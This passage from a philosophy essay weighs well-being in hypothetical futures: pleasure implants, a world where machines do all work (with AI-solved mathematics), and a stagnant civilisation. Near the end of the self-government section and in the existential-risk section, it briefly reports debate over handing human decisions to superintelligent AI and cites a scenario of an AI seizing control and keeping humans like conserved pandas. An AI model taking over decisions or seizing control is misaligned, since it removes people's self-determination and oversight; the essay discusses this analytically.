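All these scenarios offer a rich simulated life, which the implant does not. Hindriks and Douven (2018) came closer to the implant by replacing the machine with a daily pill that makes nearly all experiences pleasant for life. Only 29% of respondents would enter the machine, but 53% would take the pill. People on the pill still live among real friends and do real things, but Buscicchi points out that they give up feelings that suit the situation, so they might be cheerful at a funeral.

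Inglis (2021) argued in *The Universal pure pleasure machine* that Nozick's machine is a poor test of hedonism because it offers more than pleasure, including chances to pursue truth and beauty. Her own machine produces a constant, heroin-like high with no virtual world, and every sentient being is connected to it. This scenario is very nearly the pleasure world. She asked participants at a Chinese university whether it would be a good future that people should want to achieve, and 5.3% said yes.

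The gap between 53% and 5.3% suggests that people object less to artificial delight than to a life with nothing else in it. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because the samples and the questions differed. Inglis asked about a future for everyone, which invites moral judgements about the world as well as judgements about what is good for each person in it. The comparison with heroin may also have put people off. One study in China cannot show that cultures agree about this, but it does show that English-speaking students are not the only people who reject the pleasure world.

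### The hedonist's best case

A hedonist can accept that the pleasure world repels people. Its opponents have never lived in it, and they imagine the boredom and loneliness they would feel if they had to lie still all day. The owner of an implant feels neither, and at no point in her adult life does she miss a friend or regret an ambition. In *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, Bramble bases the case for hedonism on the *experience requirement*, the principle that something can benefit or harm a being only if it affects what that being's experience is like. If the principle is true, a friendship whose absence she never feels is no loss to her.

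Silverstein (2000), in *In Defense of Happiness*, tries to explain why people desire reality. He argues that pleasure shapes all desires, so even a preference for the less pleasant option grew out of the pursuit of pleasure and is not evidence of a separate good. But this explanation depends on a controversial theory of motivation. When people knowingly choose the less pleasant life, a defender of the theory has to say they unconsciously wish for pleasure, which is hard to test.

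The experience requirement is the more serious challenge. Objective-list theorists answer that the fact that someone doesn't complain proves little when the loss also removes the ability to notice it. Suppose an accident leaves a gifted adult with the mind of a contented three-year-old. Like Nozick's deceived artist, she doesn't complain, but most people would say that something terrible has happened to her, even if they learned that she is happier than before.

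Status quo bias does not easily explain these judgements, since making them doesn't require anyone to imagine leaving their own life. Moral feeling might explain some of them, because people may be reacting to how badly the artist's friends treat him. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer made a similar point in *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014) about pairs of lives that feel identical: readers may prefer the real one because it does some good for others. But no one is to blame for the accident, and the judgement about it holds even if the woman's work never helped anyone. A committed hedonist can still reject that judgement, but must then say that the accident benefited her.

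### Are lists of goods arbitrary?

Objective-list theorists then have to explain why their lists usually include friendship but not cleanliness, piety or skill at chess. If their only reason is that the listed things seem good to them, the lists may reflect only their education, and philosophers are unusually likely to overrate knowledge.

The usual reply is that hedonism is also a list, with one item on it. A hedonist who has to explain why pleasure is good can only point to what seems evident on reflection, and someone who thinks friendship is good in itself can do the same. Every theory of well-being therefore has to accept some goods without further argument. But pleasure is a more secure starting point than the others, because almost everyone accepts it, while each further item needs its own defence. One way to defend an item is to compare lives that contain equal pleasure. Rowland asked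 respondents to judge whether reality improves a life when nothing else changes, and researchers could test friendship or knowledge in the same way.

A list of goods looks less arbitrary if something connects its entries. Hurka connects them through human nature, and Nozick's idea of contact with reality offers another connection. On this second account, knowledge is understanding the world correctly, achievement is changing it, and friendship is sharing it with someone who really exists. Cleanliness is not on the list because it is not a form of contact with reality in this sense.

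Neither answer establishes how much weight each good should get. Nozick himself wondered how anyone could estimate what percentage of a good life happiness makes up. The weights hardly matter for most lives, since friendship and success tend to bring pleasure with them. But in the pleasure world, an enormous quantity of one good has replaced all the others, and we cannot tell whether that is a bad exchange without knowing the weights.

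### A reason to forbid it, or to regret it?

The case that people in the pleasure world lose something is fairly strong. It rests on comparisons in which pleasure is equal or the person's own habits are not involved, and on how thin the experience from an implant is. It doesn't depend on the 84% who refused Nozick's experience machine, which is the evidence most weakened by bias. Hedonists can deny the loss without contradicting themselves, but they have to accept some very odd conclusions.

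Whether an implant leaves its owner worse off depends on the life she would otherwise have had. It seems worse than a happy life full of friends and interesting work on every view except hedonism and some versions of desire theory, but it could be a mercy if the alternative were decades of severe pain. Buscicchi thinks it reasonable for people with chronic pain or depression to want to plug in. In Weijers's 2018 survey, respondents who had felt depressed in the past week were more likely to favour the machine, although he warned that he had searched through many variables to find such patterns. However, only 26% of Hindriks and Douven's respondents would enter a machine even to escape a future of almost entirely unpleasant experiences.

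Rowland's defence of Nozick makes a ban harder to justify. If people's survey answers reflect pleasure-weighted non-hedonism, they believe that reality has value but that enough pleasure can outweigh it. The pleasure world offers more pleasure than any of the survey scenarios did. A perfectionist can reply that it also takes away more, because its people lack even the appearance of friendship and achievement. But to justify a clause that permanently forbids such a life for everyone, we would need to be confident about how the loss compares with the gain, and neither the surveys nor the theories give us grounds for that confidence.

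Nozick objected to spending a whole life in the experience machine, but he did not call for a ban. He introduced the machine in a book that defends a minimal state, and in 1989 he allowed that a temporary stay could teach people something or give them acceptable pleasure in limited doses. On the evidence about individual well-being, a whole life on the implant is regrettable, and we should advise a friend against it, at least if the friend has a tolerable alternative. Whether the owner's free choice settles the matter is a separate question. A guarantee could still require, as in Nozick's original thought experiment, that the pleasure stop every two years for long enough to let the owner decide again.

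## What is lost if people no longer need to do anything?

People in the idle world keep most of what an implant takes away. They are awake, their friends are real, and they know the truth about their situation. If their lives are poor, it must be because nobody needs anything they do. The young woman who wanted to be a doctor can still learn medicine, but no patient will ever be better off because she did. How much she has lost depends on what would have made her work valuable.

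### What makes an achievement valuable?

Bradford (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, summarises her book-length theory of achievement. She defines an achievement as a difficult process that a person carries out competently and that leads to a product. The product can be worthless. Nobody gains anything from a person standing on top of Everest, yet climbing it is a great achievement and arriving by helicopter is not. Tying a shoelace is an achievement only for someone who finds it hard, such as a man with one arm. Competence matters because luck earns no credit. In *The intrinsic value of achievements* (2017), on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions, the philosopher John Danaher gives the example of winning the lottery, which is extremely hard to do but does not result from the winner's skill.

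People usually avoid difficulty, so it seems odd to value it. Bradford's explanation is perfectionist. She thinks the will is a central human capacity and that difficult activity exercises it. This implies that washing clothes on a washboard has some value. Bradford accepts that, and points out that people bake bread and brew beer at home when they could easily buy better. They usually don't use a washboard because they have more valuable things to do. *Not Always Worth the Effort* (2019) objects that her theory relies too much on the will, and proposes that an achievement can express any of several human capacities. On that view, a violinist who plays a very difficult piece without strain has still achieved something.

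Thomas Hurka puts more weight on complexity. In his half of Hurka and Tasioulas's *Games and the Good*, each goal a person achieves is worth one unit, plus one more for every other goal achieved as a means to it. Seven unconnected goals are therefore worth seven units. If the seven instead form a pyramid, with two serving the top goal and two more serving each of those, they are worth seventeen units, with one for each of the four at the bottom, three for each of the two in the middle, and seven for the top one. The units are artificial, but they illustrate why building a successful business is a greater achievement than making a single sale. Hurka values knowledge in the same way, with explanations taking the place of means.

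The value described so far is all in the process, but Hurka thinks a good result adds to it. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of someone who spends his life trying to preserve Venice. If Venice survives because of him, his life and work were better than if the city had been destroyed. For the same reason, Hurka thinks we should admire Nelson Mandela more than a chess champion, even if the champion's task was just as hard.

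### What survives when a machine could do it better?

Activities would still be difficult, and people could still become competent at them, even if nobody needed to do them. Climbing a mountain on foot is just as hard when a helicopter can reach the summit, and medicine is just as hard to learn when a machine can diagnose perfectly.

Hurka concedes that if people could produce food and cure diseases by pushing a button, they could still follow all the procedures of today's farmers and doctors, but their work would lack the value of really feeding or curing anyone. Taken literally, this is too strong, because vegetables grown by hand would still feed whoever ate them. But the grower could no longer produce a good that would not otherwise exist.

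Medicine is worse off than farming, because a patient's health is at stake. If the young woman is less accurate than the machine, a patient who lets her make the diagnosis takes a risk for her sake, and she would be wrong to ask for that. Her slightly crooked chair doesn't put anyone at much risk. Superior machines would therefore leave people only the jobs in which their mistakes do little harm to others.

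But the idle world should be compared with the jobs people actually have, and few of those are like Mandela's. Hurka notes that much business activity aims only at market share, and that nothing of intrinsic value depends on whether people drink Coke or Pepsi. Someone who sells cola for a living would lose little of this kind of value in the idle world. Bradford also counts raising a family and cultivating good relationships as achievements. These would still be open to people in the idle world, because a machine might teach a child better than her father does but could not replace him as her father.

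### Courage without danger

Aristotle raised a similar problem in the *Nicomachean Ethics* (book X, chapter 8) when he asked which virtuous acts suit the gods, who lack nothing. He thought it would be absurd for them to make contracts and return deposits. They have no dangers to face bravely and nobody to give money to, and praising them for resisting bad appetites would be tasteless, because they have none. He concluded that their activity must be contemplation, and that the human activity most like it is the happiest.

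The people of the idle world are partly in the gods' position, since they have no hungry neighbours to feed and no enemies to fight. But they can still be jealous, vain or cruel. They still have to tell friends unwelcome truths, keep promises and comfort the bereaved, and abundance gives them more need for temperance. They lose mainly courage and material generosity. Aristotle would have taken the loss of courage seriously, since he thought its fullest form was facing death in battle. But a virtue can be valuable without being a reason to keep the evil it responds to. Aristotle himself wrote that only a murderous person would turn friends into enemies in order to have a battle. Similarly, Hurka reports G. E. Moore's view that the best possible world could not contain compassion for real pain, because it would contain no such pain.

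In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015), the philosopher Shannon Vallor argues that practical wisdom, the ability to see what a situation calls for and act on it, develops only through repeated practice. People who leave moral decisions to machines may therefore lose it or never acquire it. Her examples include soldiers whose weapons select the targets and families who leave care to robots. She doesn't think the loss is inevitable, because technology can also give people more practice. Her worry applies to the idle world even if nobody there needs courage, since people would still need judgement to be good friends and parents, and to decide whether the machines are serving them well.

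### Do skills fade when machines help?

Researchers have tested this for technical skills. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to help doctors find growths in the bowel. They compared 795 colonoscopies that doctors did without the system in the three months before it arrived with 648 that doctors did without it in the three months after. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. But the study was observational, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload might explain some of the fall.

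*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 52 programmers, most of them junior, were asked to complete tasks with a software library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. That half averaged 50% in a later quiz taken without the assistant, compared with 67% for the others. The programmers with the assistant finished the tasks only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who asked the assistant to explain things generally did much better in the quiz than those who had it write the code.

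The doctors seem to have lost a skill, and the programmers failed to gain one. Neither study measured anything like practical wisdom, and both involved people who had a practical reason to want the task done. People who pursue a skill for its own sake may behave differently. Millions of people still study chess because they want to play well themselves, even though computers have been better than the best human players since around the turn of the century. The studies therefore give Vallor some support where people use machines to get a job done, but they provide very little evidence about a world in which people learn things only because they want to.

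### A utopia of games

Games like chess may offer people in the idle world a way to live well, an idea the philosopher Bernard Suits worked out in *The Grasshopper* (1978). He defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer's goal, getting a ball into a hole, can be described without mentioning golf. The rules forbid the easiest ways of doing it, such as carrying the ball there by hand, and the golfer accepts them because they make the game possible. In a passage reproduced in Broadview Press' *Philosophizing About Games*, one character wants to get to point C for a good concert. Another, who is in a race, wants to get there before Robinson and without going through B. The concert-goer cannot see why anyone should avoid B until he learns about the race.

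Suits imagined a utopia in which machines supply everything on request. He argued that people there would spend their lives playing games, and that this made game-playing the highest good. They could still build houses, for instance, because carpentry takes skill, even though they could order a house by telepathy.

Hurka rejects the claim that games are the highest good, but he thinks they have value for two reasons. Good games are difficult, and people who play them for their own sake also love the difficulty, which is a further good. A farmer who harvests by hand only because he can't afford a machine has only the first of these goods. Tasioulas replies in his half of *Games and the Good* that the main good in games is play, with achievement second. *Games and the Good Life* argues that both views are too narrow. If Tasioulas is right, the idle world is better than Hurka's theory suggests,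 because people there can play as much as they like without being especially good at anything.

Suits himself doubted that people would accept his utopia. At the end of the book, the Grasshopper has a vision in which its inhabitants can't bear the thought that their lives are only games. They persuade themselves that houses built by hand are better than houses built by machines and that scientific problems solved long ago need solving again. Eventually they outlaw the machines.

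Danaher is more confident. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019) he argues that most paid work is bad for people and that they should welcome its end, although he accepts that automation weakens the link between what people do and what happens in the world. He considers a "cyborg utopia", in which people merge with technology to stay useful, but prefers a "virtual utopia" of games and other pursuits with low or invented stakes. These pursuits need not be computer-generated, and the skills, friendships and virtues of the people who take part are real.

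*Deep Utopia* (2024), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes a civilisation at *technological maturity*, when it has developed nearly every capability that is physically possible. Its people do not need to work, and most of their leisure activities have lost their point too. A pill keeps them as fit as exercise would, and a machine shops for their tastes better than they do. They don't need to practise the piano if a change to the brain can install the skill. Bostrom thinks some purposes survive. People can set themselves goals that count only if reached by their own efforts, as in a game. Other purposes come from relationships and culture. If a friend wants you to sing at her wedding, a better singer is no substitute, and a tradition may require its followers to carry it on themselves.

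The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had discussed similar problems in a series of posts on "fun theory" in 2008 and 2009. In *High Challenge*, he argued that a good future would replace tedious challenges with better ones rather than just remove them. *Amputation of Destiny* is about the Culture, a fictional society in Iain M. Banks's novels that is run by superhuman Minds. Yudkowsky found it sad that the humans in it were no longer the main characters of their own story. In *Free to Optimize*, he suggested that powerful helpers should improve the background conditions of life but mostly refrain from fixing each person's problems, so that people's own choices still decide how their lives go. This would work for a failed business or a quarrel between neighbours, but it would not bring back the young woman's career, because a helper who could cure her patients would have to leave them ill for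 her to treat.

### Is chosen difficulty as good as real need?

Two women of equal skill might climb the same mountain in the same weather for different reasons. Ana is carrying vaccine to a village that has no other supply, while Beth is climbing because she likes it. If both succeed, Ana will also have saved lives. But if Ana would rather have taken a helicopter, she is like the farmer without a machine, and only Beth has the good of loving the difficulty. On Hurka's theory, each climb has a ground of value that the other may lack, though his remarks about Mandela suggest that he would rank Ana's higher.

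If both fail, the villagers die and Beth goes home disappointed. Ana's work mattered so much only because other people would suffer without it. Anyone who wanted to preserve that need for the sake of people like Ana would have to justify this to the villagers, and it is hard to see how they could. Losing real need may make the idle world worse in one way, but it is not a reason to keep disease or hunger. Hurka himself thinks a utopia without useful work could still be better on balance than any world with it.

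People can also recreate some of the obligation that comes with necessary work. Someone who climbs alone for fun can turn back whenever she likes, but a footballer who stays at home lets down ten teammates, even though nobody needed the match. Promises and audiences can create obligations too, but none of these makes the outcome important to anyone outside the activity. So chosen difficulty can probably replace most of what was good about most jobs, but not the best thing about a few of them, which was that the results mattered to people outside the work.

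This only helps people who choose difficulty, and it isn't clear how many would. Bradford observes that many popular hobbies are hard, though she grants that people spend much of their leisure on passive pleasures. The closest large experiment, organised by the non-profit research group OpenResearch, gave 1,000 low-income adults in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, while a randomly chosen control group of 2,000 received $50 a month. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt et al., 2024) reports that recipients worked one to two hours a week less than the control group. Leisure time increased most, and there was no clear overall increase in education or training.

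The experiment provides almost no evidence about what people would do if work disappeared for everyone and for good. The payments were temporary, and most recipients still had to earn a living among other people who worked. A pessimist could be wrong to conclude from the extra leisure that people with more freedom choose ease, because leisure can mean choir practice as well as television. Two extra hours a week are also not enough to master carpentry, and tired people may simply have used them to rest.

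### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematicians have begun to face the problem of the idle world. Thompson (2026), in *I Know Why the Mathematicians Weep*, describes how OpenAI published hundreds of mathematical results within a few months, many of them on problems that experts had failed to solve for decades or longer. A medical resident, Shanmu Jin, used ChatGPT to resolve Crouzeix's conjecture.

On 11 September, Tao (2026) published a declaration signed by him and 24 other Fields medallists in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. A week earlier, AI had solved one of the biggest open problems in the field, according to *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* (Howlett, 2026). The medallists wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of understanding. In the past, the solution to a famous problem usually contained new ideas, which mathematicians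 would spend years discussing and simplifying until students could learn them from a textbook. The medallists fear that a flood of hastily announced AI solutions will disrupt this process.

If understanding is the goal, mathematics should do fairly well in the idle world, because nobody can understand a proof on another person's behalf. Aristotle offers some support, since he thought that those who know spend their time more pleasantly than those who are still inquiring. In *A beginning for mathematics*, Litt (2026) imagines a machine that answers the most pressing open questions and explains the answers beautifully. He points out that this would not by itself make any human understand the answers, and he expects more need for human mathematicians than ever. That need depends on society continuing to value human understanding. In an earlier talk, *The End of Mathematics* (2026), Litt described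 a future in which mathematical progress stalls even though AI is far better at mathematics than people.

Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, explains in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026) that some mathematicians solve problems mainly in order to understand, while others, including him, mainly want to solve problems. He describes trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about eleven. He started with the case of cubes, unaware that Leonhard Euler had settled it more than 200 years before. He failed, but he discovered a pattern in the differences between successive powers, which later helped him understand polynomials. Euler's proof did not make Gowers's work any less difficult or instructive. But Gowers also hoped to prove the whole theorem, which was still unproved, and a child in the idle world could not have that hope.

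Some reactions suggest that this hope matters a great deal. Hugo Duminil-Copin, one of the signatories, said that he cried after OpenAI's October results and that they had "annihilated" his field. Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, explained his grief to Thompson by citing a letter in which Archimedes predicted that later discoverers would add to his theorems. Strogatz felt that Archimedes was writing to people like him. Someone who reads a machine's proof can still understand Archimedes, but it is harder for them to be one of the successors he was writing to. Those successors produce something that would not otherwise exist, which is the good that Hurka said a perfect utopia would lack.

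The grief is hard to interpret because it is mixed with fear for jobs and status. In *AI and Mathematics* (2026), on the site Proofs and Prompts, the Oxford mathematician András Juhász admits that he shares those fears, and complains that many public statements confuse them with the purpose of mathematics. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind is less sympathetic. His *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) compares solving famous problems to determining longitude, a once-prized skill that satellites have made unnecessary and nobody mourns. The comparison is weak, since navigators wanted longitude to reach port, while many mathematicians want to do mathematics for its own sake.

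Mathematicians also disagree about what to protect. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Tao warned that AI is using up good open problems like a non-renewable resource. Juhász wants to preserve people's ability to understand and explore mathematics, but not to keep problems unsolved just to protect a familiar way of working. Keeping them unsolved would be a step towards how Suits's utopia ends, with people pretending that solved problems are still open. Other proposals reward the parts of mathematics that survive. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, wants universities to credit original explanations as they have credited proofs of open problems. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, would judge mathematicians more by talks, discussion and mentoring, and less by papers alone.

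Mathematicians are a favourable test case for optimism about a world in which no one needs to do anything. They chose a hard subject that many of them love for its own sake, and they learned it before machines could do it for them. If they struggle to find a point in continuing, people who enjoy difficulty less may struggle more, although mathematicians have had only a few months to adjust.

### Governing oneself

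People can also lose the practice of self-government. Aristotle described a citizen as someone who takes part in both ruling and being ruled, and saw political life as one of the main uses of practical wisdom. Voters in the idle world choose which machines run public affairs but decide little else, and Tocqueville expected people's judgement to weaken in that position.

In November 2026 the leaders of AI companies argued in public about whether people should hand over decisions of this kind. The dispute began when *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported a debate over whether humans should willingly step aside for superintelligent AI. Some people inside Anthropic reportedly believe that sufficiently advanced systems could eventually take over some decisions. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to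 AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) recounts that Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI warned against a "handover" of society or a loss of human control. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he wrote that society should never sacrifice "legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security.

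Castro distinguishes between machines governing people and machines doing more of people's work, and notes that the industry finds it increasingly hard to keep the two apart. Machines that do more of people's work can end up governing them. For example, a minister who accepts an AI system's advice on every budget, because it has always been better than her own judgment, no longer governs in any useful sense, even though she still signs the budget.

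The games reply is weakest for self-government. People can still do carpentry when nobody needs the house, but they govern themselves only if their decisions take effect, including the bad ones. If machines would decide better, self-government means accepting worse decisions. In medicine, letting a doctor decide when a machine would be more accurate would harm patients for the doctor's benefit. Much of the harm from worse political decisions, however, falls on the people who make them, and they can reasonably choose to accept it. Children and outvoted minorities also live with the results, which is a reason to let machines advise, and perhaps to put some basic protections beyond the reach of any vote.

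The fourth clause of the specimen floor forbids only a permanent single ruler, so it does not protect self-government. Another clause could require that people make the most important public decisions themselves. Perfectionists could support this clause because governing develops human capacities. Amodei's reason, that power has to be legitimate, does not depend on any view of what makes a life good, so even a thin floor could include the clause.

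## Can a civilisation fail even if everyone in it is content?

Most of the complaints about implants and idleness don't apply to the people of the unchanging world. Their work matters, they bring up their own children, and they take turns governing. But nobody has composed a new song or proved a new theorem for ten thousand years. It would be odd to call each of their lives a failure for that reason, since most people in every age have done neither. If something has gone wrong, it is with the civilisation as a whole.

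### Catastrophes that nobody notices

Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) names failures of this kind. It defines an existential risk as one that threatens either the early extinction of intelligent life from Earth or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. Besides extinction, Bostrom lists three classes of catastrophe. In *permanent stagnation*, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity. In *flawed realisation*, humanity reaches maturity, but in a way that is dismal and beyond repair. In *subsequent ruination*, humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and then loses them.

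None of these definitions refers to how people feel. Bostrom compares humanity's actual future with the one it could have had, so people could live through a catastrophe without noticing it. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes a superintelligent AI that takes control and creates a future of almost no value, but conserves *Homo sapiens* as people have conserved giant pandas. The humans it conserves might be perfectly happy.

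The unchanging world could be a case of permanent stagnation if its scientists stopped while important technologies were still undiscovered. If they had already found nearly everything, it might instead be a flawed realisation, provided that cultural sameness is a bad enough flaw. It might also be neither. Ten thousand years of stagnation is not permanent unless something makes recovery very unlikely, and no law stops citizens from writing new songs. The loss also has to be drastic, and nobody can judge that without some idea of how much new songs and theorems are worth compared with peace, plenty and contentment.

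### Muzak and potatoes

Derek Parfit faced a similar question when he asked how many people there should be. *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life* (Parfit, 1986) compares a world of ten billion people who all live extremely well with a world of enormously many people whose lives are barely worth living. The people in the second world never suffer, but all they have is muzak (bland background music) and potatoes. If there are enough of them, their world contains a greater total of whatever makes life worth living, just as many bottles with a drop of milk in each can hold more milk than a few full ones. Anyone who ranks worlds by their totals must then prefer the second world, a result Parfit called the *Repugnant Conclusion*.

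The problem remains even if we refuse to add up totals, because a series of apparent improvements leads to the same outcome. The series starts with a world of people who live very well. The first step makes all of them slightly better off and adds many other people whose lives are worse but well worth living. This seems to be no loss to anyone. In the second step, the best-off group loses a little so that an equally large group of worse-off people can gain a great deal, which also seems to be an improvement. Repeating the two steps often enough leads to a world where lives contain little more than muzak and potatoes.

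Parfit preferred to block the series of redistributions by saying that the best things matter most, including the best kinds of creative activity, aesthetic experience and personal relationships. He considered it monstrous to say that the best-off people matter most. Suppose that Mozart's music disappears at the first redistribution, Haydn's at the second, and then Venice and Verona at later ones. Each loss could make the redistribution a change for the worse, despite its benefits. The objection has to come early in the series, because by the end the best thing left might be a bad performance of Ravel's *Boléro*, which could not justify refusing great benefits to the worst-off.

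He had a similar preference about a single life. He would choose a hundred years of extremely high quality over an eternity of muzak and potatoes, even though the small value of each drab day would add up without limit.

The unchanging world is much better than the world of muzak and potatoes, because its people still have Mozart. Parfit also conceded that a world of lives barely worth living would be less repugnant if everyone in it had one of the best experiences once. But he listed creative activity among the best things in life, and the unchanging world has lost the highest level of it, even though people still perform and listen to music. His argument therefore supports a complaint about the unchanging world, though a weaker one than his complaint about muzak.

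Parfit (2016), in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, noticed a difficulty in his own example. People like us would not lead wholly drab lives on muzak and potatoes, since some would compose long poems in their heads or think about intellectual problems, as some political prisoners have done in solitary confinement. He therefore asked readers to imagine psychologically simpler beings. The unchanging world has the same difficulty, since people like us would probably not go ten thousand years without writing a song unless somebody stopped them. Either its inhabitants differ from us in some important way, or it is less stable than described.

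### How much extra should excellence count?

Perfectionists can give great achievements extra weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view on which everyone's perfection has value, but each further unit counts for more when the person already has a higher level of it. Squaring each person's level of perfection has this effect.

Suppose one world contains a million lives at level 10 of excellence, and another contains ten million at level 2. The numbers are invented, and nobody knows how to measure excellence this precisely. The table shows the totals in millions, and its last column shows a larger version of the flat world.

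| Method | 1 million lives at 10 | 10 million lives at 2 | 30 million lives at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple addition | 10 | 20 | 60 |
| Squaring | 100 | 40 | 120 |
| Cubing | 1,000 | 80 | 240 |

If we simply add up the levels of the lives, the flat world comes out better. Squaring each level first reverses the result, but the flat world comes out better again when it grows to thirty million lives. With cubing, it needs more than 125 million, and with the tenth power, about ten trillion. Under any finite weight, each flat life keeps some fixed positive value, so enough of them will exceed any fixed total. According to the encyclopedia, Thomas Hurka made the point that such weights cannot answer the Repugnant Conclusion.

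This matters for the unchanging world because a stagnant civilisation might last longer than a creative one, since it would invent no new weapons. If it survived thirty times as long with the same population, it would contain thirty times as many lives, and its admirers could cite the last column of the table in its favour.

In practice, a perfectionist may not need to exclude the flat world at every size, because flat lives also use food, space and energy. If the resources for one excellent life could support at most thirty flat ones, cubing would favour excellence in every choice humanity could face. Parfit would not have accepted this as a full defence, because he thought a principle with a terrible implication is suspect even if the terrible case is technically impossible. But people writing a guarantee for the real future can reasonably care more about the feasible cases.

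Another objection to extra weight is that it favours the gifted. Under squaring, raising one person from level 10 to 11 adds 21 units, while raising someone from 2 to 3 adds only 5. A society that followed the rule would therefore spend its money on the gifted whenever the two improvements cost the same. The philosopher Thomas Nagel accepts some inequality of this kind. In a passage the encyclopedia quotes, he argues that no egalitarianism can be right if it would let haute cuisine and exquisite houses disappear because not everyone can have them.

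Another option is to limit how much value extra people can add. *Value and population size* (Hurka, 1983) defends principles on which extra people add more value when the population is small than when it is large. Suppose the first ten million flat lives are worth 40 million units, as under squaring, and each further ten million are worth half as much as the ten million before. The total then never reaches 80 million, so the flat world is always worth less than the excellent one, which is worth 100 million. Parfit objected that the billionth person in agony matters as much as the first, and he saw no good reason to treat lives worth living differently.

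### Picasso and Braque

In 1986 Parfit proposed giving the best things absolute priority, so that no quantity of lesser goods could make up for losing them. The encyclopedia's counterexample is that seeing a Picasso might be better than seeing a Braque, but it is hard to believe that it is infinitely better. Parfit had seen this problem himself and admitted that the view seemed to him "at times, crazy". He noted that Haydn is not as good as Mozart but is very good, that other composers are not far below Haydn, and so on down to muzak by small steps. Wherever a perfectionist draws the line, some piece of music just above it will count for infinitely more than one that is nearly as good.

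Thirty years later he tried to do without a sharp line. He argued that many comparisons are imprecise even for someone who knows all the facts. A career as a fairly successful writer might be no worse than a career as a doctor, which might be no worse than a career as a slightly more successful writer. Yet the first writing career is clearly worse than the second. A chain of "not worse than" judgements can therefore start with something that is worse than what it ends with. In the same way, small steps could lead from Mozart to muzak, with neither option better than the other at some of the steps, and Mozart could still be better than any amount of muzak.

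In *Imprecise Lexical Superiority and the (Slightly Less) Repugnant Conclusion*, Fanciullo replies that the view still has objectionable implications. Even if the view succeeds, it gives little support to critics of the unchanging world. It compares excellent lives with much less good ones, but the lives in the unchanging world are fairly good by most standards, so they probably fall in one of the zones where the comparison is imprecise.

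### How near is a comfortable world to the best one?

Perhaps critics should compare the unchanging world with the best that humanity could do, instead of with muzak. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *No Easy Eutopia* (Forethought, August 2025) that comfortable futures could fall far short of that best. They set extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1, call a future "mostly great" if it scores above 0.5, and reserve the word *eutopia* for scores above 0.9. They define the scores using gambles, so a future scores 0.5 if a guarantee of it is exactly as good as a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction.

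Their main example is a future they call *common-sense utopia*. A hundred billion people live on Earth or beyond, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that does not harm others. They can join many different cultures, science advances safely, nature has recovered, and animals suffer very little. The unchanging world lacks the variety and the science but could match this future in every other respect.

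MacAskill and Moorhouse think even a common-sense utopia might contain a hidden flaw that destroys most of its value. Its people might own conscious digital beings and treat them as software. They might have the wrong theory of well-being, and so fill space with blissful "happiness machines" when friendship and understanding also matter, or devote vast resources to friendship and understanding when only bliss matters. They might also stay in one solar system when the universe has room for far more good lives. People could be fully content with any of these arrangements. No choice is obviously safe, because a choice that is right according to one moral view may be a disaster according to another.

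To explain how one flaw could do so much damage, they suggest that value might be the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, rather than their sum. In their toy model, each of five factors takes an independent random value between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, but their product averages about 0.03. Three quarters of futures score less than 0.034, and one in a thousand scores more than about 0.48.

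The unchanging world does very badly in such a model. If it scores 0.9 each for happiness, freedom, safety and friendship, and 0.1 for cultural development, the average is a respectable 0.74, but the product is less than 0.07.

But there are good reasons to doubt that cultural development works as a multiplier. A low score for consciousness plausibly spoils everything else, since nobody in an unconscious world enjoys its music, but a lack of new music does not spoil a friendship. The model also implies that new songs and theorems are worth a seven-in-eight chance that everyone dies, which is hard to believe. A world with 0.9 on all five factors would be nine times as good as the unchanging world, so a one-in-eight chance of it, with extinction otherwise, would be better than a guarantee of the unchanging world.

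Assuming independence may also make the results look worse than they are, because wealth, openness and education tend to improve several aspects of a society together. If all five factors always took the same value as each other, the average product would be about 0.17 instead of 0.03.

### Which moral views make the target narrow?

MacAskill and Moorhouse's second argument does not depend on the toy model. They call a moral view *fussy* if few likely futures are mostly great by its standards, and *easygoing* if many are. They then try to sort moral views into these two groups.

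The clearest fussy views are *linear*, meaning that twice the resources, used equally well, produce twice the value. Humanity could reach about 20 billion galaxies, so even an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one part in 20 billion of the possible value. Size alone is also not enough if the best use of matter and energy produces far more value than ordinary good uses, because a mostly great future would then have to devote most of its resources to that best use.

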